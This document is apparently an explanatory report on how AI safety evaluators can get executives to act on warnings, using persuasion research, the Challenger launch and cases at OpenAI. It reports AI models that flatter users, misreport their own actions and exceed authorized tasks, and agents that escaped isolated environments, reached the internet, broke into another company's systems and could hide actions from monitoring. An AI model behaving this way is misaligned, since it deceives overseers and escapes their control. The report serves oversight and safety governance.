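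Making the appeal stronger doesn't seem to help. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), an earlier meta-analysis, found that more intense appeals produced more guilt (a correlation of 0.29), but the amount of guilt was unrelated to how much the appeals changed people's attitudes or intentions. Guilt appeals also made people angry (a correlation of 0.24, from eight studies). Psychologists call it reactance when people respond with anger and counterarguments to a message they think threatens their freedom to choose. Ye describes a 1991 experiment on advertisements for working mothers in which a moderate guilt appeal produced more guilt and more intention to buy than either a weak or a strong one, and the strong one produced the most anger.

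Reactance might be stronger in an executive than in a shopper, because he is used to making decisions and the person trying to make him feel guilty works for him. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* reports that people also defend themselves against guilt by rationalising or distancing themselves from the issue, and that they resist more when a message arouses shame. The evaluator would be appealing to shame rather than guilt if she implied that only a reckless person would launch this model.

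Appealing to pride may be safer, though the experimental evidence for it is weaker than it first looks. Schneider, Zaval and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of anticipated pride and guilt on pro-environmental decision making*, recruited 1,050 Americans online and analysed the answers of 987. They prompted some participants to think about the pride they would feel after a good choice and others about the guilt they would feel after a bad one. The prompt was a one-line reminder, a set of imagined choices or a short essay, and a control group got none. Everyone then made five decisions.

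| Decision | Pride prompt | No prompt | Guilt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an environmentally friendly sofa in a dated style | 60% | 59% | 49% |
| Green features chosen for a flat, out of 14, at $3 a month each | 5.25 | 5.14 | 4.72 |
| Likelihood of buying a green product within a month (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.75 | 4.58 |
| How often they planned to take green actions (1–6) | 4.32 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| Donation from a possible $10 bonus | $2.88 | $2.47 | $2.79 |

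Pride worked better than guilt on the first four decisions, mostly because the guilt group did worse than the control group, which had received no prompt. The pride group barely differed from the control group. This pattern hints at reactance, but none of the differences from the control group was statistically significant (the sofa decision came closest, with p = 0.057). On the donation, the only decision about real money, pride and guilt worked about equally well.

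The guilt prompt also didn't produce much guilt. People who received it rated their anticipated guilt at 2.51 on average, compared with 2.13 in the pride group, and they still reported more pride (3.59) than guilt. This may explain why Mayer and colleagues found that anticipated guilt matters, while guilt appeals did little in the experiments. Managers may respond to guilt that arises from their own view of a situation but ignore or resent a suggestion that they should feel it.

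Erlandsson and colleagues also measured anticipated warm glow, the pleasure a person expects from having helped. Unlike guilt, it didn't rise with responsibility, and in many comparisons it was higher when people had less responsibility to help. People seem to expect guilt when they fall short of a duty and pleasure when they do more than their duty. So if launching the deceptive model would break a written promise, the evaluator can quote the promise without telling the executive that he would feel guilty for breaking it. If the model meets no threshold, the extra tests she wants are more than the rules require, and she might instead say that the company would be the first to explain publicly how it caught a model lying to its testers.

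### Executives who already want to do good

In one study, leaders who were more motivated to help others said they were more likely to act on criticism. Chliova, Cacciotti and colleagues, in *Reacting to criticism*, asked 115 top leaders of young Finnish companies to imagine that employees or community groups had criticised their company's social conduct. The leaders, who had answered questions about their motives a year earlier, rated how likely they were to make real changes to how the company worked. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of prosocial motivation multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.52, which would raise a 50% chance to about 60%. Fear of failure made a difference only when the criticism threatened the company's long-term reputation.

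This result doesn't really contradict the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, who asked whether moral arguments work by inspiring managers to help. Chliova and colleagues asked whether leaders who already want to help act more readily. An evaluator probably can't persuade an executive to care about people, but an executive who already does may be more likely to act on her concerns. The Finnish leaders were also more willing to act on criticism from employees than on criticism from community groups.

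They were less willing when competitors had received similar criticism. This is a bad sign for AI, because if several developers' models deceive their testers, an executive may feel that his company has no special problem to solve.

These leaders were describing what they would do, and most could have done it because they were majority owners of companies with an average of 34 employees. Few heads of AI developers have that much freedom. Competition may also push out leaders who want to do good. Marginal Revolution's *Do Nice Guys Finish Last?* (2023) quotes a paper by Daniel Keum and Nandil Bhatia, who found that companies facing growing import competition were more likely to dismiss prosocial chief executives and replace them with less prosocial ones. If something similar happens in AI, the leaders most sympathetic to the evaluator will be the most likely to lose their jobs as competition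 increases.

### "Better us than them"

A well-meaning executive can turn down a plea to slow down without being callous or denying the danger. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. We are more careful than our rivals.
3. If we stop alone, they take the lead.
4. So we do more good by continuing.

An executive who believes this will not respond to a guilt appeal as the evaluator hopes. He foresees the harm as clearly as she does, but he thinks a rival would cause it anyway. He may even expect to feel guilty if he stopped, because he would be leaving the field to people who care less.

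The argument is also comfortable to believe. Psychologists call it reappraisal when people think about a situation differently in order to feel differently about it. Feinberg (2020) found that people who used reappraisal to deal with guilt and shame were happier in their jobs and less burned out, but also behaved worse at work. A comforting argument can still be correct, so each premise needs an answer on its merits.

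An employee can object that the first premise, by saying "whatever", leaves out when powerful AI will arrive. A leading developer affects the date, because its releases show rivals what is possible and attract investors to the whole field. The executive can reply that there are several strong developers in at least two countries, and that if his company vanished, the others would hire its staff and build powerful AI a little later. That seems a good reply to someone who wants the company to quit AI altogether, but it is a poor defence of this launch. Even if powerful AI is inevitable, the company does not have to launch on the planned date with a model that lies about security checks.

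The second premise, that the company is more careful than its rivals, can't be true of every company whose executives believe it. Executives know their own good intentions but see mainly their rivals' products. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. No developer appears to have judged a rival careful enough to step aside for. An executive can reply that companies do differ and that outsiders can check some of the differences, such as whether a company publishes its rules for raising concerns. But a company can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough. The premise also becomes less true each time the company launches a product despite an unresolved warning.

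The third premise exaggerates what most employees ask for. The evaluator wants a two-week delay, and a company with a three-month lead would keep most of that lead. The executive's best reply is that delays add up, and six ambiguous results a year, at two weeks each, would use up the whole three months. This is a serious point, but it supports setting a rule about which results justify a delay, and perhaps finding a faster way to run the tests, rather than ignoring the results. The company could also keep working on the model internally while it holds back the release, although any danger the model poses inside the company would remain.

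The argument depends on an unstated premise, that the company's own participation doesn't make the race more dangerous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company builds the decisive system first and 20% if a rival does. If the careful company competes and wins 40% of the time, the overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%, which is lower than the 20% risk if it stops. But if its participation makes everybody hurry, and this adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is 21% and the company should have stopped. Executives and their critics often agree that a careless rival would be more dangerous but disagree about how much the company's participation adds to the risk. Executives can reply that the others would race just as fast without them, and nobody has a good way to measure whether they are right.

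The conclusion is also open to a moral objection. Imposing a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it usually isn't excused by the fact that someone else would do worse. The executive may answer that these people face the risk anyway and would surely prefer a smaller one. That answer is reasonable if the decision actually reduces the risk. Staying in the race might reduce it, but it is much harder to see how skipping two weeks of tests would.

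### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

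This is the third premise written into company policy. It is more honest than a pledge that executives privately expect to break, and it concedes something to employees, because a company with a big lead can't use the race as an excuse. But someone has to judge how big the lead is, and the people who want to continue have a reason to call it small. A worse problem arises if every developer adopts the same condition. When several companies are level, none has a significant lead, so none pauses. A close race is probably also when executives are most tempted to cut corners.

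The change also affects which moral appeal an Anthropic employee can make. Under the old policy, an executive who continued without adequate safeguards would have broken a promise, and people expect to feel guilty about that. Now, if the company has no significant lead, pausing goes beyond what the policy requires of him. An employee can still tell him that he would be proud of pausing, but that appeal is weaker when a pause may make the company fall behind its competitors.

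### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI developers, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

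Amodei's proposal is compatible with most of the "better us than them" argument. A person can believe that others will build powerful AI and would take the lead if one developer stopped alone, and conclude that developers should slow down together. He also distinguished between steps a company can take alone and steps it can't. A developer can host embedded evaluators and keep most of its lead, but it could lose much of that lead by slowing down unless its rivals do too. The evaluators would also help test the second premise, since outsiders could see how careful the company is.

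A sceptical employee could object that calling for coordination commits an executive to very little. He gets credit for wanting to slow down and carries on at full speed until his rivals agree, which may never happen. That is a fair objection to the second and third steps. The first step doesn't depend on rivals agreeing, and employees will be able to see whether the evaluators arrive and what access they get.

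### What the evaluator can still ask

If the executive says that AI is coming anyway, the evaluator can agree and return to the particular model. She can still make a moral argument about this launch, because he hasn't yet addressed whether the company should sell hospitals a model that invents security checks.

If an executive says the company is more careful than its rivals, an employee's best opening is to ask him to prove it. This appeals to the company's own values, and test results can support it. She might propose that an outside team repeat her tests before the launch, which he will find awkward to refuse just after praising the company's caution.

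When he says that stopping alone would hand rivals the lead, she can ask how long the lead is and how much of it a two-week pause would use up. If he says the company has no time to spare, she can still appeal for collective action. She could ask him to support a rule that would also bind the rivals, or to propose to them that nobody release a model that has deceived its own testers until someone understands why. If he means what he says, he should welcome this, because it removes his reason for not slowing down.

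That leaves his conclusion that continuing does more good. She can ask him what test result would change his mind, and ask him to write it down before the next round of tests. He should resist his own standard less than one she sets for him, and he would probably expect to feel some guilt if he later ignored it. If he refuses to name any result, she has learned that more evidence is unlikely to persuade him, and she can take the transcripts to the board while there is still time before the launch.

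## When test results and incidents change a decision

An evaluator's job is much easier when an executive has said in advance which test result would change his mind. But most warnings begin as something less definite than a test result, such as an expert's unease, a few odd transcripts or a near miss. The best evidence of which warnings AI executives act on is a handful of documented decisions, five of them at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026. The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 comes from another industry, but its record is far more complete because a presidential commission questioned the decision-makers.

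### Four kinds of evidence

On Monday an evaluator reads some transcripts and suspects that a new model is covering up work it skipped. This is expert judgement, an informed belief that something is wrong, which she can't yet demonstrate. By Friday she has given the model 400 tasks, and on 36 of them it claimed to have run a security check that it hadn't run. The previous model did this on 4. She now has a measured test result, which a colleague can repeat and an executive can compare with a limit.

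A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. For example, an engineer at the company might rely on the model's report and notice only by luck that a server was still unprotected. If the same thing happened at a hospital and an attacker was the first to notice, that would be actual harm.

Evidence that arrives later is harder to dispute but leaves the company less time to act on it. On Monday the company can still do almost anything about the launch, but once the hospital has lost its records, the company can only apologise and repair the damage. People draw opposite lessons from near misses. The evaluator would say the company was lucky, while the research lead could say the safeguards work, since an engineer caught the error.

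### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. The company launches the model if staff have to show that it is dangerous, but waits if the company has to show that it is safe.

Suppose a bold executive stops a launch only when he is 90% sure of serious danger, and a cautious one allows it only when he is 90% sure there is none. The evaluator tells them both that she is 30% confident the deception is serious. Both accept her estimate, but the bold executive launches and the cautious one waits. They would make opposite decisions for any estimate between 10% and 90%, and most early warnings probably fall in that range.

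One way to choose a less arbitrary standard is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. If a delay costs C, launching with a serious fault costs L, and p is the probability that the fault is serious, then delaying is worthwhile when

p × L > C, which means p > C ÷ L

In the invented example used earlier for the business case, a delay cost $20 million. A serious fault would cost the company $50 million, and would cost everyone together $550 million. If the executive counts only the company's losses, the evaluator has to show a probability above 40%, so her 30% isn't enough. If he counts everyone's losses, anything above about 3.6% will do. (This assumes that two more weeks of testing would prevent the whole loss. If the tests would catch the fault only half the time, both figures double.)

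An executive who tells an evaluator to prove that the model is dangerous is weighing possible losses, perhaps without realising it. The evaluator can ask whose losses the executive has counted.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the space shuttle Challenger accident, described how the burden of proof was reversed in one evening. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. On 27 January 1986, temperatures were forecast to be well below freezing for the next morning's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

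The engineers' evidence was mostly expert judgement. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had inspected the boosters from the coldest previous flight and found far more soot behind the seal than after a launch at 75°F. But soot had got past the seal on the warm flight too, and when someone on the conference call asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how the seals behaved in the cold.

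Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion for joint temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. His colleague George Hardy said that Thiokol's recommendation against launching appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior manager, Jerry Mason, asked Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

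Lund later told the Commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." In his experience, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it *was* ready, and he didn't notice until days later that the roles had switched. The engineers could hardly have met the new standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved every seal would fail, he would have been wrong, because five held.

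Something similar happened the next morning with Rockwell, which made the orbiter. Ice had formed on the launch pad, and Rockwell's staff told NASA that they couldn't assure it was safe to fly. NASA's managers took this as a reservation rather than a refusal. The Rogers Commission criticised NASA for seeming to want proof that the launch was unsafe, but it also found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident. An evaluator who writes "we can't be certain the model is honest" risks the same misunderstanding, so she should also write "I recommend that we do not launch on Thursday."

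The burden of proof was only part of the explanation. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, while Mason and Lund remembered an unemotional discussion of the facts. Some data supported Mulloy's position, including tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than an actual joint. NASA could never have launched anything if it had demanded absolute proof of safety. A usable standard has to state how much evidence is enough, as well as who must supply it.

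### What NASA's rules did and didn't do

NASA had set rules in advance. After seal damage in 1985, it placed a formal constraint on later launches. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the managers above him who approved the Challenger launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

The written launch criteria also didn't cover the danger. Mulloy's own manager took part in the call with Thiokol, but Mulloy testified that he hadn't told Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, about the argument, partly because nobody had violated a launch criterion. A crew inspecting the pad for ice measured about 8°F on part of the right-hand booster and didn't report it because no criterion covered surface temperatures. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said NASA wouldn't have launched if the criteria had included a 53°F limit. He had the benefit of hindsight,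 but his claim is plausible because he would have needed only a thermometer to apply the limit.

Near misses made matters worse. The Rogers Commission concluded in its chapter on the history of the joint that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise or fix the problem and eventually treated it as an acceptable risk. Aldrich later found that the booster project hadn't classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, which would have required it to report each case to his office. An AI developer could make the same mistake by logging a model's false reports as ordinary errors.

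NASA couldn't call Challenger back after launch, but an AI developer can often withdraw a model within days, which makes some mistaken launches much less damaging. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, or stop thieves who have already copied it from using it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

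OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the launch decision in unusual detail. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. But the model had scored well on OpenAI's automated behaviour tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

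OpenAI had no rule for how to act on the testers' unease. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it used its tests for deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It writes that "we" decided to launch and doesn't name anyone. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, and it later described the launch as "the wrong call".

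The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. A calculation with invented numbers shows why he may be right. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel that something is off in 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Once they have said so, the probability of a fault is

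(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A favourable A/B test should lower the estimated probability that an update is faulty only if faulty updates are less likely than sound ones to please users. Many people like flattery, so a sycophantic update may please them more. If so, OpenAI's popularity figures were not evidence against sycophancy, although they looked more scientific than a tester's hunch. The evaluator has a similar problem when an executive points to the safety tests that her deceptive model passed.

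"Slightly off" is a weak warning, and testers probably say it about many harmless updates. OpenAI could record testers' hunches before each launch and check them a month later to see how often they are right. A hunch from a tester with a good record could then be treated almost like a measurement.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when its metrics looked good. This shifts the burden of proof towards the company, although OpenAI didn't say how strong a signal would have to be.

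### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. Van Rootselaar is the suspected shooter in a February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people and injured 27, according to The Standard.

The Wall Street Journal first reported what happened inside the company. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. The Standard writes that the company's leaders decided against it. Fortune (2026) describes the same report as though the dozen employees had made the decision themselves, so who made the decision is less certain than the decision itself.

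OpenAI has confirmed other details. In a statement in 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, the company said it had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", considered referring it to law enforcement, and concluded that the activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

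OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the threshold was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", but the Standard quotes it as a "credible *or* imminent plan". The attack came about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so a threat in June might have been credible without being imminent. Such a threat would meet only the Standard's version of the threshold.

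There are good reasons for a high threshold for police referrals. Many people write about violence to a chatbot because they are novelists, or angry, or curious. If, hypothetically, only one in a thousand flagged accounts belonged to a future attacker, referring all of them would send the police to 999 people who weren't going to hurt anyone for every future attacker. It would also teach users that the company reports their private conversations. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June would have prevented the attack.

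Even so, a threshold clearly blocked a warning here. Some people who had read the messages thought the police should know, but the company judged their concern by a rule written for more urgent threats. OpenAI's leaders could still have said no without a rule, so this case doesn't show that the company should have had none. But a better rule might have offered an option between a ban and a police referral, such as an independent review by a threat assessment specialist whenever several employees disagree with the outcome.

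Sam Altman apologised to the town in an April 2026 letter that referred to its "irreversible loss", Fortune reported, but by then it was too late for the warning to matter.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July and September 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from computing environments meant to isolate them, and in July they also broke into another company's systems. OpenAI paused some of its training after each incident.

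The August decisions had two separate causes, the July incident and a test result for Astra, a model that was not involved in the incident. Astra did well enough on preliminary evaluations that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which the company had already defined in its Preparedness Framework. Roughly, a model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

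OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is nearly the reverse of the Challenger discussion, because the company's inability to show that Astra was below the threshold was enough, and the evaluators didn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. Three and a half weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

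OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Here, too, the company had to produce evidence before continuing, but it explained the two-week pause as a decision to take the time its safety standards needed rather than as the automatic result of a threshold. It cited the incident, Astra's results and the speed of its own research as reasons for urgency.

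After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found several ways out, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

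The pause also led OpenAI to train its frontier models without internet access, which it intends to continue until it considers its safeguards adequate, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports. After the July incident, OpenAI had only reduced the connections, keeping some for purposes such as logging. Its agents then found weaknesses in almost every service it had kept, so a near-total ban during training was easier to defend than a list of exceptions.

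It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had enough evidence to restart. The company set the standard, ran the tests and decided that it had passed. Putting the burden of proof on a company protects people less if the company also decides whether it has met that burden. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety groups, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

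### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers' findings were almost the same as those of the evaluator in this report. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking first (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

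Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model hadn't quite met "the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up on a hard task. But it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that The Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them.

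Outsiders therefore can't tell whether "the bar" was a number that OpenAI had set before the tests or a judgement that its leaders made after seeing the results. In 2025, after the GPT-4o launch, the company had promised to let deception and unreliability block a release. The shelved model had both faults, so the promise may well have influenced the decision, but Jain's reported comments don't mention it. The reports also don't name the person who made the final decision.

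Being able to compare the model with its predecessor probably made the researchers' case easier. The claim that a model deceives people more than the last one did leaves less room for argument than the claim that it deceives people too often, which requires agreement on how often is too often. OpenAI could also keep selling the predecessor. Evaluators who test only the new model can't make this comparison, so they should run the same tasks on the old one.

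The timing suggests that the test results were not the only reason OpenAI shelved the model. Shelving it a day before the company's annual developer conference must have been embarrassing, but OpenAI did so within days of pausing training, in a month when its chief executive had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. OpenAI might have gone ahead with a release in June despite the same results.

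### Whether a rule in advance makes evidence work better

The cases only partly support a common view among people who write safety frameworks, which is that evidence is most likely to change a decision when the company has agreed beforehand how to respond to it. The view is sensible, because before a test nobody knows whose project will suffer, so people can agree on a fair standard. Once the results are in, the team that spent a year on the model has a strong incentive to find the standard too strict.

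| Decision | Main evidence | Rule in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, January 1986 | Engineers' judgement and earlier seal damage | None on joint temperature; a launch constraint, waived | Launched |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Testers' unease, against good metrics | None on sycophancy | Launched, then withdrawn |
| ChatGPT account, June 2025 | Employees' reading of the messages | Police referral threshold, judged unmet | Banned, not referred |
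| Astra, August 2026 | Preliminary test results | Critical cybersecurity threshold | Development slowed |
| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | Incidents, plus Astra's results in August | No specific trigger known | Training paused |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results worse than the predecessor's | "The bar", details unpublished | Release shelved |

Astra in August is the best example in favour of defining thresholds in advance. Executives can easily dismiss a finding like "We can't rule it out." But because OpenAI had already defined the Critical level, its evaluators didn't have to persuade anyone, with a launch approaching, that such a capability would matter. Thiokol's engineers did have to persuade people before a launch that temperature mattered, and they failed.

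But the kind of evidence predicts the outcomes in the table better than whether a rule existed. When staff relied mainly on their own judgement, leaders went ahead anyway, whether there was no rule (GPT-4o) or a rule whose criteria the case didn't meet (the ChatGPT account). When leaders had unfavourable test results or an incident, they slowed down or stopped, even when no specific rule is known to have required it.

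Six decisions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the cautious ones all date from August and September 2026, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny and some of its staff were campaigning for change. The sample is also skewed because ignored warnings become public more often than heeded ones.

A rule seems most useful for evidence that is measurable but uncertain. An incident may get attention without a rule. A hunch rarely meets a rule's threshold, so an evaluator who has one should try to turn it into a measurement before the launch review, or at least ask who will consider it if it meets no threshold.

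That last question matters because people tend to use thresholds in a way that the people who set them may not have intended. "If the model reaches this level, we must stop" leaves open what to do below that level. But a busy manager easily turns it into "if the model hasn't reached this level, we needn't stop", as Mulloy did when he treated the fact that no criterion had been violated as a reason not to tell the shuttle programme's manager about the engineers' objections. The police referral threshold was different, because OpenAI presumably meant it to limit referrals as well as to require them. A company should state whether a threshold only requires action once it is reached or also settles what to do below it.

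The company could also write a rule for test results that fall below the threshold. For instance, if two evaluators independently object to a launch, a separate team might have to repeat their tests within three days. Executives will reasonably worry that this lets any nervous employee hold up a launch, since companies soon make exceptions to a rule that stops too many harmless launches. But three days is a short delay, and the company could drop the rule if a year of repeated tests found nothing.

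A safety rule fails when the person it inconveniences can waive it. The Rogers Commission criticised NASA for having no system that required every level of management to consider waivers. An AI developer could require that any exception to its safety framework go to the board before release, along with the evaluator's own description of the test result. The company could still rewrite the framework first, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

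### Incidents and forecasts

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI acted mainly because of public embarrassment, not because of rules or test results. Researchers had warned for years that AI agents might escape their developers' control. OpenAI halted training for safety reasons in August 2026, after its agents had escaped, and did so again after another escape. On this view, evaluators who forecast a problem should expect leaders not to act on the forecast until it comes true.

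Executives can't doubt the facts of an incident the way they can doubt a forecast. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the July breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company would say this whether or not it was true, because it would rather seem to have planned ahead than to have acted out of fear.

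However, the argument doesn't explain the decision to slow down Astra, which was based on tests of a model that had not yet harmed anyone. OpenAI first published its framework in 2023. A capability threshold in such a framework describes something no model can yet do, and executives commit the company to a response if one ever can. OpenAI made that commitment before the July incident, though the incident may have made the company more willing to keep it.

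Incidents don't reliably change leaders' decisions either. NASA saw damaged O-rings on several flights and became more comfortable with them. One likely difference is that the July incident harmed an outsider, who reported it publicly, so nobody at OpenAI could have dismissed it as routine. Near misses that stay inside a company are easier to explain away, and an evaluator who learns of one should write down how close it came to causing harm before her colleagues get used to it.

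Waiting for incidents also means accepting whatever harm the first one does. OpenAI's agents did limited damage in July, but the next company to learn this way may be less lucky, and a catastrophe could leave it no chance to correct its mistakes. People also tend to fix only the most recent failure. Cutting off internet access during training is a sensible response to agents that reached the internet, but it doesn't stop a model from misreporting its own work.

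The evaluator could use a recent incident to point out to the executive that a model that misreports its actions would make the next escape harder to notice, and ask for a test of misreporting before the launch. If she tells him only that models might one day deceive the people who oversee them, he can agree and do nothing. The weeks after an incident are probably also the best time to ask for a written threshold, while executives still remember why they might need one.

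## How pay, equity and promotion change the response

An executive who accepts that a model may be dangerous still has to decide whether a delay is worth its cost, and he may bear some of that cost himself. His reward structure is the pay, equity, promotion, praise and penalties that attach to his decisions. It can affect his answer to the evaluator in three ways:

- it puts a personal price on waiting;
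- it can make harm seem less likely to him than to someone with nothing at stake, which psychologists call motivated reasoning;
- it can weaken his moral motives by turning a question of right and wrong into one of money, which economists call crowding out.

Better test results may correct a biased estimate, but they don't make a delay any cheaper for him.

### The price of a delay

Suppose the executive owns a share *s* of the company, and a delay would cost the company *C*. The delay then costs him *sC*. If he launches now, there is a probability *p* of serious harm. He would feel guilty about it, and *G* is the money he would give up to avoid that guilt. He might also have to return some of his pay, an amount *K*, which is known as a clawback. If a delay would prevent the harm, he delays when

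p × (G + K) > s × C

In this invented example, *C* is always $400 million.

| Situation | Expected cost to him of launching | Cost to him of delaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, G = $500m, K = 0, s = 2% | $5m | $8m | Launch |
| New tests double p to 2% | $10m | $8m | Delay |
| p stays at 1%, but a moral appeal doubles G to $1bn | $10m | $8m | Delay |
| G = $1bn, but he owns 4% | $10m | $16m | Launch |
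| The same, with a clawback of $800m | $18m | $16m | Delay |

The executive who owns 4% of the company has the same conscience and evidence as the one in the row above, and launches only because he owns twice as much. An employee with 0.001% would lose just $4,000 from the delay, so at *p* = 1% she would favour delaying if avoiding the guilt were worth more than $400,000 to her. She and the executive could therefore disagree about the launch even if they were equally moral and well informed.

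*Prosocial Managers, Employee Motivation, and the Creation of Shareholder Value* (Kajackaite and Sliwka, 2019) models a manager who divides a company's resources between profit, of which he gets a share, and a social cause he cares about. He gives less to the cause as his share of the profit grows. The paper also cites research by Masulis and Reza, which found that companies whose chief executives owned more shares in them tended to give less to charity.

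A generous manager may still be good for shareholders. In laboratory experiments by Kajackaite and Sliwka, participants playing employees worked harder for managers who had earlier donated more to charity. Their extra effort fully made up for the profit the managers gave away. Many AI researchers joined their companies because they worry about safety, so they might work harder for an executive who takes it seriously. In that case, delaying a release for safety would cost the company less than the forecast loss in sales.

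The inequality leaves out a lot. It assigns guilt a fixed dollar value, which most people who feel guilty would find strange. It also ignores any guilt the executive expects to feel about delaying, for example towards the team that built the model. An extra $8 million may mean little to a billionaire, who might care more about beating a rival. Delaying may also fail to prevent the harm. If more testing would prevent it only half the time, he would launch in all five cases. The inequality also assumes that his rewards don't affect *p* or *G*.

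### How rewards affect the estimate of danger

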